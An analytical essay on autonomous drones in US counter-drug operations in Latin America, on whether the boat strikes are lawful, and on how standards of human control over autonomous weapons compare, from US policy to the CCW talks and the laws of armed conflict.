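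Corsair drone boats are already on patrol off Panama. The US Navy brought them to an exercise that ended in mid-August, and Panama's security ministry arranged to keep them for a mission with its own air and naval service. According to a Pentagon account, *Seapower Magazine's Corsair Autonomous Surface Craft Help Patrol Panamanian Waters (2026)*, the boats detect and monitor vessels, which helps crews tell routine traffic from traffic worth investigating, and crewed craft then do the intercepting. It describes the Corsairs as a complement to Panama's "decision-making authorities", not a replacement for them.

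*What Will Growing MQ-9 Presence Mean for SOUTHCOM?* (South, 2026) cites reports that the Pentagon has moved Reaper drones from Africa to Latin America and supplied several to Colombia and Ecuador. Officials in both countries have confirmed that they are receiving the drones. The experts South interviewed expect more surveillance and more options for strikes. A SOUTHCOM spokesman told South that uncrewed systems help partner countries make "informed interdiction decisions".

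### Which steps have machines taken over?

People still pilot many drones from the ground, so the number of drones in the region is a poor guide to how much of an attack is automatic. The targeting cycle is a better guide.

| Step | Strike on a boat | Patrol and boarding |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Intelligence points to a boat, and drones also search | Drone boats and aircraft sweep the area |
| Fix | Drones help to identify it | Drones send radar and camera data, and people judge what is suspicious |
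| Track | Drones help to follow it | Drones, crewed boats and aircraft follow it |
| Target | SOUTHCOM decides to attack | Officers decide to intercept |
| Engage | US forces destroy the boat from the air | A crew stops and boards it |
| Assess | Aerial video shows the wreck | People search the boat and question those on board |

Machines clearly do the navigating and waiting, and part of the finding, fixing and tracking. Saildrone, for instance, advertises software that picks vessels out of camera images and detects when one is not broadcasting the identification signal required of large ships. SOUTHCOM has not explained how much of the work of identifying targets for the strikes is done by software and how much by analysts. The Maritime Executive reports that SOUTHCOM uses uncrewed systems to identify and track targets, and that it orders the strikes itself on the basis of intelligence.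 None of the accounts from October to December 2026 describes a machine choosing whom to kill.

A mistaken drone report can contribute to a decision to kill a boat's crew, and the US military has not published how often drone reports have contributed to strikes.

### What Donovan wants

Gen. Frank Donovan, the SOUTHCOM commander, previously ran the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office that buys autonomous systems in bulk. In Defense One's *Q&A with SOUTHCOM commander Gen. Frank Donovan* (2026), he said that most of the systems he was considering for the region were for "domain awareness", or knowing what is moving through an area. He told Congress in March that he also wanted autonomous systems to "greatly increase lethality". DefenseScoop (2026) expected the new command's drones to support interdiction, patrols and "kinetic strikes", among other missions. On a War on the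 Rocks podcast, Donovan explained how he hoped to move from experiments to disrupting whole cartel networks.

By October his language had become more combative. He told Sanchez, in an interview for Breaking Defense, that autonomous systems were "not just for testing anymore" but "taking the fight to the enemy". The equipment he asked for, though, was for reconnaissance. According to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he wanted a river drone to learn how criminal networks move drugs on rivers and where they hide their boat-assembly sites.

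His earlier remarks to Defense One show more clearly where the human decision might move. He wanted commanders to delegate, "all the way up to lethal effects", without always having a person in or on the loop, though he added that someone is always involved because nothing is truly autonomous. He also wanted to move away from drones that a pilot steers into the target through a camera. He complained that people always object by asking about collateral damage and the final decision to go ahead, and answered that approval to launch a weapon, "or even put it in place, is lethal".

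He is right if the target is a known jetty, since approving the launch is then close to approving the attack. For a weapon that waits for boats nobody has seen yet, he is in effect arguing for standing authorisations, though he did not say he had issued any.

His reason has little to do with smugglers. He said that for a quarter of a century American commanders could stay over a target unthreatened and speak directly to the squad on the ground, but they must now prepare for wars in which the enemy cuts their communications. That is not the problem in the Caribbean. In CSIS's *Autonomy and Affordable Mass in Latin America and the Caribbean*, Henry Ziemer describes the criminal groups' jamming and air defences as far short of what US forces have faced in the Strait of Hormuz. Smugglers' boats also take hours to reach land. Of the usual pressures to let weapons fire without approval, only the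 cost of staff matters much here, and it comes mainly from watching an enormous area. A navy can reduce that cost by automating the search while leaving the decision to attack with an officer.

Ziemer recommends testing new surveillance drones in the region because conditions there are real but comparatively forgiving. He warns that success there should not be the only measure of a system. The warning applies even more to supervision, because there might be nobody able to recall a drone in a war with a capable enemy, even if a person can always recall it off Panama.

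### Have the strikes reduced smuggling?

Trump has claimed that every boat destroyed saves 25,000 American lives, which cannot be anywhere near right. At that rate, 74 strikes would have saved 1.85 million people, more than twenty times the roughly 80,000 Americans who died of drug overdoses in 2024. Most of those deaths involved fentanyl, which traffickers bring in mainly by land from Mexico, while the boats in these waters mostly carry cocaine.

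On whether the strikes deter people from smuggling by sea, Ziemer finds that US drug seizures "have not meaningfully declined" since the strikes began, contrary to what the administration has said. He infers that traffickers have probably moved to other routes and less visible methods.

Seizures are an imperfect measure of smuggling because they depend both on how much cocaine is moving and on what share of it the authorities catch. If smugglers send 1,000 tonnes and the authorities catch 10%, seizures are 100 tonnes. If the strikes then deter a fifth of the traffic but extra patrols raise the share caught to 12.5%, seizures are still 100 tonnes. Something like this is possible because, Ziemer writes, about a quarter of the deployed American surface fleet was in the Caribbean at one point. His finding is therefore good evidence against a collapse in smuggling but weaker evidence against a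 modest fall.

Boarding a boat leaves the crew alive to be questioned, an advantage that seizure totals don't measure. The Maritime Executive notes that Coast Guard interceptions are consistently non-lethal, and that drug enforcement veterans value what live suspects reveal about smuggling networks on shore and their mid-level leaders. A cartel can easily replace the crew of a go-fast, but what the crew knows may lead to someone harder to replace. A strike destroys that source of information, along with any phones and documents on board.

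A strike also destroys the evidence that would show whether the military was right. When the Coast Guard boards a boat, it records whether there were drugs, and over hundreds of boardings it learns how reliable its suspicions are. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican critic of the strikes, has cited Coast Guard figures showing that about a quarter of the suspect boats it boards carry no drugs. If the strikes had the same error rate, about 18 of the 74 boats struck would have carried no drugs, with roughly 60 people on them. The true figure may be much lower, because the military may demand better intelligence for a strike than the Coast Guard does for a search, and some of the boats the Coast Guard found without drugs may have belonged to smugglers who had thrown the cargo overboard. But the strikes will never produce the records needed to determine the error rate, and engineers would need the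 same records to train or test software that recognises smugglers.

Joint Task Force Western Hemisphere can board vessels as well as destroy them. In the last week of August it destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed four people. On 28 August, according to SOUTHCOM's *Interdiction of Narco-Terrorist Refueling Vessel, Aug. 28, 2026* (2026), Marines and sailors from the same task force boarded a ship in the eastern Pacific that was supplying smugglers with fuel. They searched it without incident, took the people on board to Ecuador and then sank it. The operation shows that links to a group the US government calls terrorist do not by themselves rule out taking people alive. It does not prove that the task force could have boarded the boat in the Caribbean, because a refueling vessel is much easier to catch than a go-fast boat.

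### War or law enforcement?

Whether the strikes are lawful depends largely on whether the United States is at war with the cartels. Police and coast guards may use lethal force only when it is necessary to protect someone from an imminent threat to life. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack people for belonging to the enemy's fighting forces, even when those people pose no threat at that moment.

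In early October 2025 the administration told Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" (a war between a state and an organised armed group) with cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations. The administration argues that the cartels knowingly send drugs that kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, that this amounts to an attack, and that the president may respond in self-defence. News organisations reported that a Justice Department opinion also considers the cargo a military target because the cartels use drug money to pay for armed violence.

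The administration has also argued that it did not need approval from Congress for the strikes. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally gives a president 60 days to obtain approval once US forces are in "hostilities". Officials said the resolution did not cover these strikes because they came largely from drones, too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. If that reading is correct, replacing people at the front with machines gives a president more freedom to use force, and the resolution would hardly restrain a campaign by autonomous weapons.

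Critics answer that selling drugs is a serious crime but not an armed attack. A non-international armed conflict requires an organised armed group on the other side and fighting of a certain intensity, and the crews of these boats have not been fighting the United States. A terrorist designation allows the government to freeze assets and prosecute supporters, but not to kill them. Even in a real war, a man paid to carry cargo might be a civilian. In October 2025 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the strikes violated human rights law and called for a halt. The dispute was still open more than a year later, when *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) covered the strike of 30 November.

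On the public facts, the critics have the better case. The administration's strongest point is the number of overdose deaths, but the legal test depends on fighting, and almost all of the shooting has come from one side. Secret intelligence could show that some of these groups are planning armed attacks, but to support the administration's case it would have to show much more than that a boat was carrying cocaine.

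The first strike also left two men alive on the wreckage, and a second attack killed them. The Pentagon's law of war manual uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, so the second attack would be hard to defend even if the war were genuine. The administration said that the admiral in command had acted lawfully to make sure the boat was destroyed. People made that decision and had time to think about it, but the case also shows a danger in automating the last two steps of the targeting cycle together. A weapon programmed to keep firing until nothing is afloat would attack survivors every time, unless its designers had also programmed it to recognise them and stop.

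The choice between war and law enforcement also determines how much a machine could lawfully do. Police rules require somebody to judge whether a particular person is about to kill, and nobody can write that judgment into a target profile in advance. In war, a commander could at least try to describe a class of targets, such as a particular group's armed speedboats. An administration that treats smuggling as war therefore removes one of the main legal obstacles to autonomous interdiction, whether or not it intends to.

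### From watching to destroying

A navy that suspects a boat can respond in several ways before destroying it. These responses escalate, and a mistake does more harm at each step.

| Response | What a machine could do | If the boat is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Find it, follow it and alert a crew | The navy wastes time, and the people on board lose some privacy |
| Warn | Hail it by radio, loudspeaker or lights | The crew is delayed and perhaps frightened |
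| Board | Guide a boarding party to it and film the search | The crew loses part of a day |
| Disable | Foul the propeller or shoot out the engine | Someone must repair the boat and rescue the crew, if the shot did not hit them |
| Destroy | Fire | The crew dies |

In practice the third and fourth steps often happen in reverse order, because when a boat refuses to stop, crews have to disable its engine before anyone can board it. US Coast Guard helicopter crews have worked this way for more than 25 years. They order the boat to stop and fire warning shots ahead of it. If it keeps going, a marksman shoots out its engines with a rifle.

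Machines can already watch boats and could issue warnings, and people can correct a false alarm at either step and apologize for it. These first two steps also produce information. If a crew stops and explains what it is doing, that helps to clear them, which silently following the boat with a drone for six hours may never do.

Software that scores boats should be careful about treating fleeing from a drone as suspicious. After 74 strikes, an innocent fisherman also has good reason to flee, so if fleeing raised a boat's score, the campaign would cause false alarms.

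Boarding will need people for a long time. Drones can guide crews to the right place, and the decision to search is easy to reverse, so better detection helps most here, with the least risk of harm. Boardings are limited mainly by the number of crews and fast boats within reach. Poor countries with long coastlines are severely short of both, and that shortage is the best practical argument for Corsairs and Voyagers, which save crews from spending their days searching empty water.

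Disabling a boat is the hard case because a shot meant for a replaceable engine can hit a person. On a go-fast boat, the helmsman may stand a metre or two in front of the engine, with fuel close by, while both that boat and the one firing at it are bouncing. Even a perfect shot leaves people adrift, perhaps hundreds of kilometres from land, so a mistake is reversible only if a rescue vessel is near. A line that tangles the propeller would be safer than a bullet, and a machine might reasonably deploy one after a person had approved it and confirmed that help was on the way.

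Destroying a crewed boat is irreversible, whether or not a human makes the decision. Ziemer reports that traffickers have begun to experiment with uncrewed semi-submersibles, which ride so low in the water that they are hard to see. These may be an exception, because a machine that sank one by mistake would destroy only a boat and its cargo. The machine would first have to establish that nobody was inside, however, and a drone's camera cannot see through a hull.

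## What do governments mean by human control?

Governments widely agree that people should keep control of lethal force, but they disagree about who has to exercise that control and when. Suppose that at 06:00 on a Monday, Commander Reyes signs an order sending an armed drone boat into a strait for 72 hours. The order allows the drone boat to attack any speedboat of a certain model with a mounted gun. At 03:00 on Wednesday, it detects a speedboat that fits the description. Reyes is asleep. Lind, the watchkeeper ashore, has a screen showing this drone boat and several others, and a button that will stop the attack if the satellite link is working.

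Some of the proposed standards concern what Reyes knew on Monday, and others concern what Lind can do on Wednesday. One of the standards would probably have prevented the order.

### Appropriate human judgment

Under the American standard, set by Directive 3000.09, designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The people who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. No clause requires a person to approve each shot, although War on the Rocks notes that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite such a requirement.

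Most of what the Department of Defense requires concerns the weapon and the people trained to use it. Engineers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. Its controls must show operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The department's directive accepts that some mistakes will happen, since it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while carrying out the mission.

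Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three officials must approve it before troops receive it. The table applies these rules to typical cases.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank an officer selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
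| A supervised gun that protects a crewed ship or a base from a sudden or massed missile attack | No |
| A supervised weapon that protects a deployed drone from objects such as boats or other drones | No |
| An autonomous jammer that disables equipment without lethal or physical force | No |
| A drone that searches a wide area for a type of vehicle and attacks it | Yes |
| Any autonomous weapon that selects people as targets | Yes |
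| An approved autonomous weapon whose targets or surroundings have changed substantially | Yes, again |

The exemption for protecting drones could matter a great deal to persistent patrols, because a drone boat that spends three days among armed speedboats will probably meet several that seem threatening. The exemptions for bases and crewed ships apply only to attacks that are urgent or come in large numbers, but the one for deployed drones has no such condition. If Reyes instead ordered the drone boat to fire only on armed speedboats that threatened it, with Lind supervising, the navy could argue that this was self-defense and needed no review.

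When a review does take place, officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target. Before fielding, they must also see evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways, and that somebody is monitoring whether its surroundings have changed. These checks are sensible for a weapon that stays out for days, but officials apply them to a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone sends it into a particular strait.

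It is hard to tell how strict the reviews are. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver, which the deputy secretary of defense can grant "in cases of urgent military need". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* deals with notifying Congress of waivers.

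### Has the American text changed?

The deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026, apparently without a new public version, so the January 2023 wording remains the best guide to Pentagon policy.

The presidential memorandum that set the deadline in June asked for an update that ensures the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, followed by annual reviews. It does not use the phrase "human judgment". Its nearest equivalent is "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. Lind's job fits that definition, but a navy might claim to fit it too if it changed its drone boat's software after learning that the boat had sunk the wrong vessel.

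Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn against a rushed revision. He worried about accidents, and also that an adversary might trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, which might then close its bases to US forces. He asked, among other things, whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

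Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's refusal of the AI company Anthropic's limits on military use is a clear sign that it is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The refusal is weaker evidence than a change to the directive would be, because a government can reject a supplier's limits and still keep its own.

Congress may also write the standard into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would make the Pentagon "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stronger than the directive, which only requires designers to make that judgment possible. A navy could comply with the directive by giving Lind a stop button, but the bill might require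 it to show that he was paying attention. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, but it doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it.

### Tanks that scatter

Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate level". *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, criticized the 2023 revision for this omission. Noah Tan points out in a July 2026 Just Security article that the omission is deliberate. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that they had left the phrase flexible because the right level varies with the weapon's surroundings.

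There is a good argument for flexibility, since a rule that gave a person ten minutes to consider each target would leave a ship defenceless against missiles. But flexibility also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that the Pentagon has broken its own rule.

Tan wants to keep the directive's basic categories and clarify them. His best example concerns the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan asks whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks supposedly from the formation. If the drones attack something unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original group is responsible.

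A reasonable answer would depend on whether the drones, or another sensor, had kept each tank in view. If they had, the commander's selection still identifies those particular tanks, wherever they have gone. If they lost sight of the tanks and had to search again, they are now attacking any tank they find in the area, and the directive explicitly states that a type of tank is not a specific group. The Pentagon could state this rule in one sentence, and it would also help at sea, where an officer might mark three speedboats in the evening and find a dozen similar ones around them in the morning.

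Tan also wants the directive to cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, since the autonomy may lie in a network of systems rather than in any one weapon. This supports CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as part of the weapon system. He says Project Whiplash, a reported American effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, might eventually produce weapons that count as fully autonomous.

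Tan is less convincing when he says that, on a natural reading, the US military doesn't currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon. The directive sets out how such a weapon can get approval, and the Pentagon won't say which weapons have received it. Tan acknowledges that the Pentagon has never directly said that it isn't deploying them.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review new weapons, brought the phrase into use in 2013. It argued from two claims that most people accept. The first is that a machine should not use force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompt appears, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Article 36 included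 the word "meaningful" to rule out this second case.

Article 36 later listed what such control would involve. The technology should be predictable and reliable, and its users should understand it. They also need accurate information about where they are using it. Somebody must be able to act in time, and a person must be accountable. On this view, Reyes's knowledge on Monday and Lind's opportunity to intervene on Wednesday both matter.

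American diplomats have resisted the word "control". In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, they argued that the important question is whether a weapon carries out its commander's intentions, and that automation sometimes does this better than a person can. This is true of a missile that corrects its own course, which may hit the tank its crew chose when an unguided shell would have hit the house next door. The argument is less helpful when the commander has only described a type of target, such as "armed speedboats", and the difficulty is deciding whether a boat she has never seen fits the description.

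Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to make the phrase acceptable to armed forces in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They proposed that operators should make conscious decisions, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to know that the attack is lawful. The weapon must also have been tested and its operators trained. A homing missile would meet these conditions, and Reyes's order might too, if she knew enough about who would be in the strait during the following three days. This definition is quite close to the American standard, and much of the remaining disagreement is about how much a commander can know in advance.

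### A philosophical account

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more precise meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on theories of free will, particularly the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. For example, a man who would stop if he noticed a child in the road has control over his driving that a sleepwalker lacks.

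Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for a machine to be under human control:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may justly blame them for its effects.

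The tracking condition suggests a practical test. Engineers can list facts that would have made the commander hold fire, introduce one of them in a trial, and see whether the weapon behaves differently. Harpy would fail a trial with an ambulance parked next to the radar, because the radio signal would be the same. A drone boat would fail if it attacked a gun-carrying speedboat whose crew had raised their hands.

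On this account, a machine that reliably held fire for the right reasons could be under control even if nobody was watching it. Someone who approved targets without reading about them, however, might not be in control. I think this is the account's most useful feature, because it focuses on what would stop a bad attack.

The account's weakness is that nobody can list every reason a decent commander might have for holding fire, so a weapon can pass a hundred trials and then fail in a situation nobody foresaw. The account also sets no limit on how many such failures a defence ministry should accept.

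### The Red Cross limits

The ICRC relies less on a general phrase and more on specific limits. In May 2021 it proposed banning two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It proposed restricting all others through some combination of limits on the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces use the weapon, along with effective human supervision.

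These limits would hardly inconvenience a ship's close-in gun, but several would be hard on a persistent drone.

| Limit | Gun defending a ship | Drone boat patrolling a strait |
|---|---|---|
| Target only objects that are military by nature | An anti-ship missile clearly qualifies | A speedboat usually becomes military only through the way somebody uses it |
| Keep the duration short | The crew can switch it on when they expect an attack | Staying for days is the purpose |
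| Keep the area small | It covers a few kilometres around the ship | It may roam over the whole strait |
| Limit the scale | It can fire only at what approaches the ship | It can attack until it runs out of ammunition |
| Use it where there are no civilians | The crew can often warn aircraft and boats away | Fishermen and ferries are there every day |
| Supervise it and be able to switch it off | A sailor sits at the console | Supervision depends on a distant watchkeeper and a data link |

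The limit on target type would affect Reyes most. The ICRC gives "military by nature" as an example of such a limit. A state that adopted it could still send a drone to hunt for air-defence radars, but not for speedboats. The ban on targeting people would probably not settle her case, because the target profile describes a boat, even though there are people on board.

Time limits protect less than they appear to, because orders can be renewed. In the earlier example, 5,000 boats pass through the strait each month, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. If armed enemy speedboats are as rare there as smugglers, about 500 boats would pass in 72 hours, five of them enemy boats. The software would flag four or five of those, along with about five innocent boats. If Reyes's order lasted one hour, only seven boats would pass, and the expected number of false alarms would be about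 0.07. But if she renewed it automatically every hour for three days, the total would again be about five.

A short time limit therefore helps only if somebody checks the situation again before renewing the order. Reyes might learn, for instance, that a fishing festival had begun. A limit on scale, by contrast, caps the damage. If the drone boat had to stop after one attack, it could sink at most one innocent vessel. With this software, however, the first boat it attacked would be slightly more likely than not to be innocent.

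### The wording in Geneva

Most of the international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also restricts landmines. Its members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each one a veto.

A group of government experts has been looking for common language on autonomous weapons. In 2023 its members, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should "when necessary" limit the types of targets these weapons can engage, and the duration, area and scale of their operation. These limits resemble the ICRC's list, but each government decides what is necessary.

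The Dutch chair of the group then drafted possible elements of an agreement, which delegates called the "rolling text". The May 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combines the Americans' "judgment", the campaigners' "control", and an adjective from Britain's existing policy of "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, found that Australia's partners use three different policy formulas on the same legal foundation.

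In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, more than 70 supported it. The group's final report, adopted in September 2026, was weaker than they had hoped. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes it as heavily watered down after the United States and Russia gradually weakened the text.

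For Reyes, the meaning of the phrase would depend on the word "context". One government could correctly use it to require a person to approve each attack because the strait is full of fishing boats, while another could correctly use it to allow a standing authorisation because the enemy is capable and the data link is jammed.

### China's definition

China has supported the idea of banning a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2018 paper for the talks, it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: the weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and can learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. In 2022 China used similar features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It treated others as acceptable if people kept control and could suspend them at any time.

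Hardly any armed force would want a weapon with all five features, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. Such a ban would therefore cover almost no real weapons. Lind's stop button would be enough to exclude the drone boat from the unacceptable class, even if he had only four seconds to use it. China can therefore support a prohibition without giving up much. A count of governments in favour of "a ban" is not very informative unless it includes what each would ban.

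### Wednesday, 03:00

The speedboat is now in front of the drone boat. The standards make quite different demands of the people involved.

| Standard | What Reyes has to do on Monday | What has to happen on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Take appropriate care and use a drone boat that senior officials have approved for this kind of mission | Nobody has to act, as long as the drone boat stays within the time and area she intended |
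| Meaningful human control, in Article 36's version | Understand how the drone boat chooses targets and what else will be in the strait | Somebody must be able to act in time |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Understand the likely effects, unless somebody else in the chain does, and accept that others may blame her | The drone boat must hold fire for the reasons that would have stopped her |
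| ICRC limits | Choose a clearly military target and keep away from civilians, which rules out this order | Lind must supervise effectively and be able to switch the drone boat off |
| CCW draft of May 2025 | Exercise judgment and control that suit the context | Whatever her government thinks the context requires |
| China's test for acceptable weapons | Keep the drone boat under human control | Lind must be able to suspend it |

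Suppose the speedboat belongs to the police of a neighbouring country. They use the same model, with the same gun, and on Tuesday night they entered the strait to look for a missing ferry. Reyes could have found out on Monday what boats the neighbours use, as a careful commander would have, but she could not have known about the ferry.

Under the American standard, the attack could go ahead without anyone breaking the directive if Reyes's estimate on Monday was reasonable. Article 36's standard depends on Lind, who might have heard about the ferry on the radio. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard would require the drone boat itself to react to something like a flashing blue light or a police radio call.

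The navy could avoid most of this by having Lind approve each attack. With the traffic and software assumed above, he would review nine or ten boats in three days, or one about every eight hours. The drone boat would then be semi-autonomous under the American rules and would need no senior review. It would still not meet the ICRC's limits on targets and civilians, but those limits would no longer apply because they cover only autonomous weapons. Since Lind would have so few decisions to make, the navy could justify leaving him out only by pointing to a broken data link or an enemy who attacks too fast for him to respond.

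### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, where the pro-treaty states hoped to begin formal negotiations. According to Jurist, a legal news service, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to obtain a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Some of the states counted as open may have been quite hesitant, but a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

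The conference began badly. On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account of what happened to the proposal afterwards:

| When | What happened to the text |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | Square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded all the operative parts. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate" |
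| Friday afternoon | A new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 02:00 | The draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 03:30 | "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone |

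Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate reportedly explained that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to any negotiations. Løvold attributes more of the last-minute resistance to Russia than to the United States, though he holds both responsible for the result.

The loss of "negotiate" may matter less than the other deletions. In 2019, on Russia's own initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the treaty five years later. But that committee was asked to write a convention from the start. The experts on autonomous weapons have 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument that may not be binding, and their mandate no longer mentions prohibiting anything. At the end they will recommend whether the instrument should become a protocol, and any member can still refuse.

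The United States told the conference that it preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The pro-treaty states replied that governments had not written the laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind.

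Russia is right that existing law applies to these weapons, and nobody in Geneva seriously disputes it. But Reyes's order suggests that the law isn't specific enough to guide a commander, because governments are far apart on what she and Lind would have to do. The stronger argument against a treaty is the practical one that, if the states most likely to build these weapons stay out, it will mainly restrain states that had no plans to build them.

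Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concluded that states serious about such rules would have to pursue them elsewhere.

Governments have given up on consensus in the CCW before and written their own treaty, the Ottawa ban on anti-personnel mines. The General Assembly is another possible forum because it decides by vote. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with Russia among the three, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. A treaty made either way would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind Russia or the United States only if they joined.

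## Is an order given at launch still a lawful decision hours later?

The law of armed conflict gives attackers three main duties: to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid excessive harm to civilians, and to take precautions. Governments set these out in 1977 in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but its military manual contains its own versions of all three. Persistent weapons make each duty harder to meet, because each depends on facts that can change between launch and strike.

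### What an attacker owes

Article 48 requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a legitimate target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at that time. A lorry that an army borrows from a farmer is therefore a target while it carries troops, but stops being one when the farmer gets it back. A target profile based on the lorry's shape and heat will match it in both cases.

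An attack on a military target can still be illegal. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is "excessive" compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It sets no ratio, and it allows some attacks that the attacker knows will kill civilians. Both the expected harm and the military advantage can change quickly. A bus may stop beside the target, or the target may lose its value because the battle has moved on.

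Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to warn civilians when circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The duty to cancel is the hardest to reconcile with an unattended weapon, because someone has to learn that the facts have changed and then contact the weapon in time to stop it.

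### Nine hours above a road

Suppose an enemy army supplies its front along a valley road, using six-wheeled lorries taken from local businesses. The army has closed the road to civilians, and for a week Major Okoro's drones have recorded only military traffic there. At dawn he launches a loitering munition that can fly for nine hours. It will dive into the first six-wheeled lorry it detects on a 20-kilometre stretch of the road, and he can call it off by radio until it dives.

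| Time | What happens | What it means for the order |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Okoro launches the munition. The road and the fields beside it are empty | Any lorry that comes along is probably military, and a strike would probably harm no civilians |
| 09:00 | No lorry has appeared | The order still looks sound, but Okoro's latest pictures are three hours old |
| 10:30 | Fighting breaks out near a town at the end of the road | A careful officer would now expect civilians to flee |
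| 11:15 | Enemy soldiers abandon the checkpoint that kept civilians off the road | Okoro's main reason for treating every lorry as military has gone |
| 12:00 | Families start leaving the town on foot, in cars and in farm lorries | The target profile now fits civilian vehicles |
| 12:05 | A farm lorry with eleven people on board reaches the munition's search area | Unless somebody intervenes, the munition will dive into it |

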